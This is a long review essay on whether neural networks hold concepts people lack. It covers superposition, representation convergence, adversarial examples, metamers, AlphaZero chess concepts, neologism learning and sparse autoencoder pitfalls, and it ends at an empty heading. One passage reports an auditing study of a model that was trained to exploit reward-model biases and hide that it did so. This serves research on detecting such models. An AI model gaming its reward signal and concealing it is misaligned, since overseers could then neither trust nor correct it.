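In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), Longon, Klindt and Khosla had earlier trained a separate SAE for each network, which avoids the first problem. They mainly used a stricter score that pairs the neurons of two networks and averages the correlations between partners. Mixing lowers this score sharply. Suppose each neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and each neuron in the other mixes three features equally. The best pairs then correlate at only 1/√3, or about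 0.58, even if the networks have the same features.

In toy networks that stored 64 features, decoding greatly raised the score with 16 or 32 neurons. It lowered the score with eight, perhaps because those networks had dropped most of the features and had few left in common. Longon and colleagues then trained two copies each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), from different starting weights. Decoding raised the score at both ViT layers they tested. In ResNet50, it raised the score at the deep layer but lowered it at the middle one. They suggest that the middle layer's simpler features may have needed little decoding, so that the SAE's errors outweighed the benefit.

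Scores also depended on which networks Longon and colleagues decoded. With linear regression, scores generally rose when they decoded only the network that made the predictions. When they decoded both networks, scores fell below those for the raw neurons in every case except the toy networks with 32 neurons. A researcher who tried only the second approach would have concluded that decoding makes networks look less alike. Longon and colleagues also acknowledge that an SAE might raise a score by building new representations instead of recovering the network's own.

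We therefore don't know how much superposition lowers the scores of real networks. The derivation assumes that features lie along straight directions and are uncorrelated, but real features often occur together. The figure of 0.09 also assumes that the two codes are independent, which may be far from true. In the toy models of superposition, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Two networks that learned from the same data might therefore arrange their features in similar ways, and superposition would then lower their scores much less.

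### Are networks converging?

Many researchers have drawn a far more optimistic conclusion from similarity scores. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn different tasks from different kinds of data. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and text would be two kinds of shadow, and better networks would get closer to the objects that cast them. (The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a broader claim of this kind about all minds.)

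"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three main reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so a network trained on more tasks has fewer options. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to reach it. Training also tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well, which narrows the options further.

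Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that the ones that did well on many tasks were more similar to one another than the weaker ones were. They then compared image models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten closest pictures in the image model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Better language models had more matches with the image models.

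This would be surprising if every network invented its own concepts. But similarity scores can be too high as well as too low. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why larger models may score higher by chance:

- CKA gives unrelated networks a score above zero, and this score grows with the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. In their repeat of the original comparison, some models had eight times as many neurons in a layer as there were inputs.
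- Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more layers to choose from, so their best match tends to be higher even if there is no real similarity.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures. They repeated the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and found the score τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

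(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative results set to zero. If a pair of models scores 0.7 and τ is 0.6, for example, the corrected score is 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the count of shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

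Superposition might account for part of this pattern. Liu and colleagues point out that larger models need to compress their features less, so their scores could rise with size even if their concepts stayed the same. They also suggest that compression distorts large distances more than it disturbs neighbours, which would explain why the neighbour counts held up better, but they have not yet worked out the mathematics for neighbours.

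### How fine the agreement is

Counting shared neighbours can overstate how alike two models are when the collection is small. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten closest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles, so two models can agree on them without organising cars in the same way. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with much larger collections. The nearest neighbour in an image model could then be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in a language model could be a caption about the same make of car.

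The share of nearest neighbours that image and language models had in common fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pictures to 0.8% with 15 million. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the agreement between image and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

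Longer captions improved the agreement between language and image models, but the improvement levelled off at between 100 and 250 words, well below the agreement between two image models. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. Among the older ones, those that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge agreed more with image models, but the recent ones did not continue this trend.

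Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, defend the original hypothesis against parts of both critiques. They argue that the shuffling correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They consider it an open question whether networks are converging on the same overall arrangement.

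They also point out that the ten nearest neighbours are closer in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter. This explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. It doesn't explain why scores for pairs of models of the same kind fell so much less on the same collections, so the difference in detail between image and language models is probably real.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) ran into a similar problem in trying to settle what networks share. It separates the pattern of relations between inputs from the distances between them. It notes that the measures in earlier work differed in what they compared as well as in scale, so it also compared networks by the shortest tree of links that connects all the inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues calculated that about 88% of the links that image and language models shared were between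 an input and its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeated the local comparison instead of testing the overall pattern.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. It concludes that learning makes models less alike, and that the similarity left after training comes from their shared design and data. The high score for untrained models shows that similarity needn't come from learning about the world. But the drop after training is harder to interpret, because we would also expect it if training gave the models similar features but packed them into different codes.

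Researchers still interpret this evidence very differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the case for convergence "already overwhelming", but accepts that nobody agrees on what the networks are converging to. The results so far best support a modest claim, that capable networks share broad categories and roughly match in which things they represent as similar. The results don't yet show that networks share finer distinctions, where unfamiliar concepts would be easier to miss.

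### From other networks to people

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that they have the same concepts as people. Two networks could both learn a concept that nobody has noticed, which would raise their similarity score. Nearly all of these networks were also trained on photographs and text that people produced. Their agreement may therefore reflect what people choose to record, and might not extend to a network trained on something else.

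*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence alone can't determine what a representation is about, and that researchers need to study how a system uses it in a task. For example, a cow detector and a grass detector would look alike on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues make a related criticism of RSA, arguing that it has produced contradictory findings about image networks and primate vision because researchers drew the wrong conclusions about mechanism from its scores.

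Direct comparisons between networks and people find some agreement. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks and people judged the similarity of images in much the same way, even though the networks had been trained on seemingly unrelated tasks. Longon and colleagues compared networks with brain scans of four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. They used linear regression to predict the responses of a brain region involved in recognising what is in a picture.

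SAE features predicted these responses better than raw neurons did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the ViT. These figures are for one person, but Longon and colleagues report much the same pattern in the other three. The SAEs learned only from the networks, not from brain data, so some of the apparent difference between networks and brains probably came from encoding.

But this comparison tests only how well network features predict brain responses. Regression can give weight to the features that help and give the rest no weight. A network could therefore predict a person's responses very well and still have many concepts that the person lacks. To look for those concepts, researchers would have to reverse the test and find network features that human responses can't predict. Such a feature would be only a candidate, because brain scans are noisy and may miss distinctions that people make.

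## The evidence that networks use concepts people lack

The best-known candidates for features that people lack come from adversarial examples. These are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that a network then misclassifies, for example by labeling a dog as a cat. Szegedy and colleagues described such images in the same paper that compared neurons with random directions. Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Hewitt and colleagues cite them as a reason to expect that the gap between human and machine concepts will never close completely.

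### Adversarial examples as features people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that a network fooled by an adversarial example is responding to a real pattern in the image. Photographs contain many patterns that help to tell dogs from cats. Some, such as the shape of the ears, survive small changes to the pixels. Ilyas and colleagues called the ones that don't "non-robust features" and described them as highly predictive, brittle and "incomprehensible to humans".

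The definition can be made exact for a task with two classes, written y = +1 for dogs and y = −1 for cats. A feature f turns an image x into a number. It is useful if its sign tends to match the class:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, where ρ is above zero

It is robust if it still points the right way after the worst small change δ that an adversary could make to each image:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, where γ is zero or more

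A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second for every such γ. Suppose a feature that measures a faint texture has the value 0.1 on every photograph of a dog and −0.1 on every photograph of a cat. Its sign separates the two perfectly in unaltered photographs. But if an invisible change to a photograph can shift the value by 0.3, an adversary can change it to −0.2 for every dog and 0.2 for every cat.

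The main evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered images until a network gave them a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, the training set would have looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a reply to their paper, recounts that the new network still did well on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. Learning from the visible content of the training images would have taught the network wrong answers, so it must have learned from the invisible changes.

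In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues instead removed non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on these images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the features seem to help with the task. They would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, since both could have learned the same faint patterns from similar data.

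Even on this account, it isn't obvious that people lack a concept. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these features because our eyes are not sharp enough, or because we cannot grasp patterns spread finely across a whole image. Only the second would be a conceptual limit, since people know what a marking is even though they can't see the ultraviolet markings on a flower. The paper also describes experiments in which people shown images made by two adversarial methods agreed with the machine's labels well above chance, so people can at least partly understand some of these images.

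### Adversarial examples as interference

An unfamiliar encoding could produce the same mistakes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain them by interference, the false signal that overlapping features add to one another. If εᵢ is the overlap between feature i and a target feature such as "cat", and an adversary raises feature i by a small amount δᵢ, the reading for "cat" changes by

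δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + … + δₘεₘ

If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by only 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the "cat" reading. Ordinary photographs activate too few features at once for the errors to build up this way, but an adversary can choose a combination that no ordinary photograph would produce. The errors then pass to the next layer, where they can cause more interference.

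On this account, all of the network's concepts could be human ones. The altered image of a dog might contain faint traces of stripes, leaves and wheels, whose directions in the network all overlap with the direction for "cat". Their sum looks like noise to us because they have nothing else in common.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on the toy models of superposition, with 100 features stored in 20 neurons. They trained 30 models on data of varying sparsity, from inputs in which every feature was active to inputs in which each feature was active 10% of the time. As in the original experiments, sparser data led to more superposition. They then looked for the change to each input that most damaged the model's reconstruction, limiting the change to a tenth of the average input's size. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable to these changes, with a correlation of about 0.99 for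 an attack taken from the original work on toy models. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability where the models stored features in opposite pairs.

Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which makes the models harder to compare. So Gorton and Lewis also trained models to be robust and measured the effect on superposition. They used adversarial training, in which half of the training signal comes from inputs altered to fool the model. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained models stored fewer features per neuron and were harder to fool. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. Adversarially trained models were often even harder to fool than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

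For a real network, they used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its activations and measured how accurately the SAEs reconstructed them. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks had less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more dictionary entries. In the network's last stage, the average rose from 126 entries to 351 under the stronger of two attacks, but only to 128 under the weaker one.

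The reconstruction result also fits the rival explanation. An SAE's reconstruction improves when a network has fewer features, and if Ilyas and colleagues are right, robust training should remove non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but removing some non-robust, non-human features would produce much the same SAE result.

They also offer an answer to the experiment with wrong labels. They suggest that the alterations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", so a new network trained on them can learn something useful for ordinary images. This suggestion is one line in a table, and no experiment supports it. It also assumes that the features that overlap with "cat" in the first network have something to do with cats in the second network as well, since otherwise the training wouldn't help with ordinary images.

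Gorton and Lewis admit that they could not vary superposition in a real model. They showed that robustness affects their indirect measure of superposition, but they could not show that superposition makes a real network vulnerable or how much of the vulnerability it explains.

### Squeezing the last layer

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to vary superposition in at least one layer of an image classifier, by inserting a narrow layer just before the output. A network that sorts pictures into ten classes through a layer of two neurons has to use overlapping directions for its classes. The researchers can read these directions from the weights, and they know what each one means because the classes have names such as "truck" and "ship".

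They began with an artificial task, where the true class of any altered input could be recalculated. When the narrow layer had as many neurons as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, the changes found by a standard attack closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random changes.

This task also helps explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently when the inputs were uncorrelated, and an attack on one worked on another only 5% of the time. With strongly correlated inputs, the arrangements were nearly the same and 98% of attacks transferred. This partly supports the assumption that Gorton and Lewis needed, since networks that learn from the same photographs may overlap their features in similar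 ways.

In real image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues predicted the side effects of an attack. If w is the direction of each class, an attack that turns a truck into a car should change the reading for any other class c in proportion to

w_c · (w_car − w_truck)

In one example, the reading for "ship" rose and the reading for "horse" fell, as predicted. Across many attacks on networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two neurons, 0.59 when it had five and 0.16 when it had ten.

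Attacks still succeeded on networks with ten neurons for ten classes, where overlaps in that layer predicted very little. Something else must have made those networks vulnerable, perhaps superposition in earlier layers or non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues therefore say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. In their view, the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the answer. Brittleness would then result from how the network encodes the feature, and we could learn little about the concept from it.

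| Finding | Explanation by non-robust features | Explanation by interference |
|---|---|---|
| An altered image often fools several networks | They learned the same faint patterns | They arranged their features in similar ways |
| Making networks robust costs accuracy | They lose useful patterns | They have room for fewer features |
| Networks learn from altered images with wrong labels | The alterations are real evidence for the new label | The alterations contain traces of many useful features |

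Both explanations could be partly true. The experiment with wrong labels still favours the first, because nobody has tested the alternative explanation of its result. But known, human-labelled classes are enough to produce adversarial examples, so finding an adversarial example doesn't show that a network has a concept people lack.

### Inputs that a network treats as the same

Adversarial examples depend on differences that a network responds to and people don't notice. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the reverse, differences that people notice and a network doesn't respond to. The term "metamer" comes from research on colour, where it refers to lights that contain different mixtures of wavelengths but look identical because they affect the eye in the same way.

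The researchers made a metamer for a network by recording its activation for a natural image at one stage, then adjusting random noise step by step until it produced almost the same activation at that stage. Every later stage depends only on this one's output, so the network also gave the two images the same label. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore when they recognise an object, people should have been able to recognise the metamer too.

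Participants sorted metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. They did worse the later the stage that the researchers had matched, and for the last stages they were close to guessing. Most of the last-stage metamers looked like noise, and the participants' mistakes had no reliable pattern. The same thing happened with two networks that recognised spoken words, and with networks that had learned without labels. Poor matching doesn't explain these results, since the activations of a metamer and its original usually had a correlation close to 1.

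One test of whether two concepts are the same is whether the same changes leave both unaffected. By this test, the network's concept of "dog" differs from ours. A rotated code can't explain the result, because two inputs with the same activation have the same value along every direction, so no probe or SAE could tell the noise from the dog at that stage.

Superposition could still explain it. In the layer that stored cat, car and poetry in two neurons, an input with all three concepts gave the same values as an empty one. A metamer may be a similar collision, where the noise activates an unnatural mixture of ordinary features that add up to the activation for a dog. A search that starts from noise would probably find such collisions, even if ordinary photographs almost never cause them.

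If interference caused both metamers and adversarial examples, making a network harder to fool should also make its metamers easier for people to recognise. The evidence is mixed. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that robust training helped the most of the remedies Feather and colleagues tried, although it didn't close the gap between human and network recognition. But Feather and colleagues also found that some changes made metamers more recognisable without making the network more robust, so the two problems are at least partly separate.

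Many of the differences seem to be quirks of individual networks. Other networks tended to recognise one network's metamers when people could, and to fail when people couldn't. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) made images that each matched several networks, by switching between the networks every few steps. With suitable settings, these images looked natural and recognisable even when they matched late layers. If the networks had shared a non-human concept of a dog, images that matched several of them should have looked as strange as one network's metamers.

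The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search for images that a network treats alike. When this search was applied to late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised its images much more easily than metamers, although the images differed more from the original photographs. This doesn't show directly what people would see, but it suggests that the images a network treats as "the same dog" include many that look like dogs, and that the search from noise picks out some of the least recognisable.

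Metamers are better evidence that networks lack parts of our concepts than that they have extra ones. A network that classifies noise as a dog has failed to learn something about dogs. It may be detecting a feature of the noise that is unfamiliar to us, but if another network doesn't detect the same feature, that feature is unlikely to be a property of dogs that people have missed.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

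AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network. This finding leaves open what else the network contains.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that the program has and people don't. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through the possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation that the search preferred and one that it rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and looked for a direction v that gives a higher reading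 at each step of the preferred line:

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activation at the same step of the rejected one. If a plan was meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality was reversed. The researchers favoured directions that use few neurons, and compared the preferred line with several rejected ones to reduce the risk of mixing concepts. They took their positions from games in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero had learned the concepts behind such positions late in training.

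An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For a standard set of strategic themes, the directions separated unseen examples correctly at least 90% of the time. Strengthening a theme's direction inside the network also made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses that direction.

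The search produced many directions, including some that matched familiar concepts and others that fitted only a single position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove both kinds.

The first was teachability. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions that involved the concept. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. A concept passed only if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For the rest, brief training on examples could bring the student to a level that otherwise took 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

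The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted the independent directions that each set covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857, even though the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each set. A concept passed only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave a closer match than those from human games, however many directions were used. This removed another 27.1%.

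The second filter is weaker than it sounds because it measures whether grandmasters' games evoke a pattern in AlphaZero's network, not whether any grandmaster has the idea. A player might understand a plan but rarely get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly a matter of judgement and that a complex new concept may be closely related to known ones.

### Teaching the grandmasters

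Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

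| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues tested only four players and call the study a proof of concept. They note that the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves, but they doubt it because players at this level already do that. A second group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this. The study included a comparison of that kind for the student networks but not for the grandmasters.

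In a puzzle for one of the concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move leaves Black's king more exposed. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero advances a pawn in front of its own king to gain space, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

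Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting weaknesses for long-term aims while improving piece placement. They admit that this description may not capture the concept, and that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common in how AlphaZero represents them. A direction in the network connects the puzzles, but the English description would fit much of ordinary chess.

An unfamiliar encoding can't easily explain these results, because the researchers had already found the directions and the players didn't need to read the network's encoding. They saw only positions and moves, yet some of the world's best players missed three quarters of the answers at first. But a player can miss a move without lacking a concept. Provoking a pawn, gaining space and sacrificing a queen are all familiar ideas, and AlphaZero may differ mainly in when it applies them. Schut and colleagues lean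 towards this view. They suggest that people learn rules about what matters in a position, such as bringing the king to safety early, and that AlphaZero never learned them. They deliberately use the term "superhuman knowledge" for both new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge and knowledge that people don't have at all.

One grandmaster failed to learn a concept that fits the same pattern, playing for space while behind in material. Schut and colleagues report that the player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in another afterwards, because it seemed to let the opponent keep the extra material. The researchers thought that learning the concept might simply take more examples.

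Whichever description is right, the concepts that the players learned are new but not alien. The study couldn't have found an alien concept, because it kept only those that a student network could learn from examples. Other cases remain open. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a baffling 37th move. According to Hewitt and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out the general concept behind that move.

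Schut and colleagues think their method could work on other AI systems, including those used in science and medicine, but they have tried it only on chess. Chess is a much easier case because its experts have recorded their knowledge over centuries, and a program's rating shows that it plays better than they do. Researchers would have neither advantage with an unfamiliar direction in a medical model, so they would need new experiments to learn whether it was a discovery or a mistake.

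### New words for machine concepts

The concepts the grandmasters learned had no names, which would make them hard to discuss. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin words for machines' concepts, as they already do for their own new ideas. A word such as "doomscroll" survives because it is precise enough to be informative and general enough to be used often. People can also combine a new word with old ones.

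They consider the objection that new terms are unnecessary because a long description in existing words could always replace them. They concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but point out how awkward life would be without the word "house", and that nobody could then form "houseboat" or "courthouse". If every machine concept does have such a description, the case for new words is about convenience and does not depend on any concept being alien.

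Researchers can add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. To capture a model's idea of a good answer, researchers had Google's model Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between the best and the worst. Gemma wrote in rich, effusive language when asked for an answer that was extremely "good" in this sense, and refused to answer when asked for one that was extremely "not good". It gave the effusive answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the refusals 3.2. The new word therefore revealed something about the model's preferences, but anyone can understand a preference for effusive answers over refusals.

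*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* developed the method further. The researchers trained words for seven simple properties, such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers. On average, using the word in a request moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, had a second model summarise its replies, and put the summary into the request instead of the word. This worked almost as well, at 83%. Gemma could therefore put most of what it had learned into plain English.

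Single-word synonyms were less effective and much odder. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced some flattery, and asking for a "tiny" one made answers somewhat more likely to be wrong. The strangest was "lack", which Gemma gave as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply of a second Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

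This is a small example of an unfamiliar encoding. People already have the concept of brevity, and only the word attached to it is strange. The word also affects a second model, so the association isn't unique to Gemma, but Google built both models and they may have learned it from similar training.

One experiment came closer to a non-human concept. The researchers trained a word for answers that Gemini would score as more probable than a reference answer. People can state this definition but couldn't sort answers by it at a glance. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the word, compared with 28% when it contained only a few examples. Part of what Gemma learned may have been the familiar concept of brevity, because 63% of its answers were also short. When the researchers asked for answers that were both more probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short, so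 Gemma wasn't relying on brevity alone. However, only 24% of those answers were more probable than the reference answer.

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the concept first and then trained a word for it. This shows how to name a concept that someone has already found, but not how to find one that nobody suspected. Kim and colleagues imagine a talking chess program that would do both, giving one of its own concepts a name such as "super_chess_37" and setting puzzles to suit the player, but nobody has built one yet. The AlphaZero study is the closest so far to a full demonstration, which would start with an unlabelled direction in a network and end with a person who can use the idea.

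## How interpretability tools can make an unfamiliar concept look familiar

People can mistake an unfamiliar concept for a mixture of familiar ones, as well as the reverse. A reader's comment on Lawrence Chan's essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an example. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics is studying a model that monitors a physical system, and finds a direction whose value rises when the system gets warmer and also when two separate pockets of different gases mix. These changes seem unrelated, so the researcher calls the direction polysemantic. But it tracks a single quantity, entropy, which roughly measures how many arrangements of the molecules would look the same from outside.

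A physicist could show that the two triggers belong together. Take one mole each of helium and argon at the same temperature, in two chambers of equal size. Removing the wall between them lets the gases mix, which raises the entropy by

2R ln 2 ≈ 11.5 joules per kelvin

where R is the gas constant. Heating the two gases from 300 to about 476 kelvin without mixing them raises the entropy by the same amount. If the direction tracks entropy, its value should rise equally in both cases. If it merely combined "warm" and "mixed", there would be no reason for the two rises to match.

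The researcher in the example could learn about entropy from a physics lesson, because other people already have the concept. With a concept that nobody has, everyone would be in the researcher's position and might mistake a label like "warm, or mixing" for a complete description.

### One concept split into two

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split a concept across several entries without any human judgement. Suppose a network has three perpendicular directions of length 1, for warmth, mixing and entropy. A warm gas activates warmth and entropy, and two mixing gases activate mixing and entropy. An SAE with a separate entry for each direction needs two entries at strength 1 to rebuild either activation, so its sparsity penalty is 2. A single entry pointing halfway between warmth and entropy can rebuild the warm gas activation by itself at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41.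 The same is true of an entry halfway between mixing and entropy for the mixing gases. If warming and mixing rarely happen together, training therefore favours these two combined entries. They would be accurately labelled "warm gas" and "mixing gases", and no entry would stand for entropy.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in tests of ways to audit a language model. The model was a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on invented documents about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. In the audits, SAE features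 pointed to individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but not to the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

The SAE probably missed the concept because it was rare in the training data, rather than because of the sparsity penalty. The researchers had trained the SAE on general text that did not include the documents. The concept was also easy to explain in English. Still, an auditor who relied on the SAE would have seen a list of odd habits with ordinary names and missed what they had in common.

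### The fat giraffe

An SAE may also produce an entry for a familiar concept that the network doesn't use. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, imagines a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers process the words and reduce them to about fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from these variables alone, so they can draw a giraffe without using the concept "giraffe".

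Bushnaq expects that an SAE trained on the later layers would still have entries for "giraffe" and "elephant". Each request names one animal, so one entry per animal gives a much sparser description than fifty variables that are all active at once. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". These entries would match the drawings very well and be easy for people to label.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions about new cases. If someone set the fifty variables to suitable values, the later layers would draw a unicorn, even if no unicorn had appeared in training. A list of known animals gives no reason to expect this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's. The explanation "It recognises the giraffe entry and draws a giraffe" could meet the first standard but would fail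 the second.

The fifty variables in the example are also familiar, so the SAE has only replaced one set of human concepts with another. But if the network drew animals using fifty properties that no person had ever thought of, the SAE could still have an entry for "giraffe", and nobody reading its labels would suspect that anything was missing.

One reply to Bushnaq is that language models do many different tasks, only a few of which matter for any one input. A variable for an animal's height is irrelevant to Latin grammar, so even variables that work together within a task are inactive most of the time. A dictionary of limited size also has no room for a thousand entries per task, so using fifty for the animals might work better. Both points make the problem less likely in a language model, but the second also implies that a larger dictionary, with room for "fat giraffe", could describe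 the network's method less well than a smaller one.

Bushnaq later gave a related counterexample, in which the network uses both sets of concepts. It represents a thousand animals as points in a space of fifty attributes. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, and read the elephant direction. Others apply rules such as "a furry animal may cause trouble for people with allergies", and read the furriness direction. The same activation can therefore be written in two ways:

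activation = sum of (animal strength × animal direction)

activation = sum of (attribute strength × attribute direction)

The animal features and the attribute features each add up to the full activation, so a dictionary can't include all 1,050 at their true strengths without doubling it. If the dictionary contains only the animals, a circuit that reads size appears to have up to a thousand small connections, one for each animal, and if it contains only the attributes, a circuit that stores a fact about cats appears to have fifty. Halving every strength would allow the dictionary to include both sets, but then every circuit would look complicated.

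Critics replied that an elephant in this network is just its attributes, since the network cannot mark an animal as an elephant independently of its size or colour. Bushnaq answered that the elephant direction still matters because particular circuits read it, and that a description in attributes alone would make those circuits very hard to recognise. Bushnaq proposes working out the circuits first and then inferring the features from the directions they read and write. Both examples are imaginary, so they show that an SAE could mislead in these ways, but not how often it does.

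### Readable labels from an untrained network

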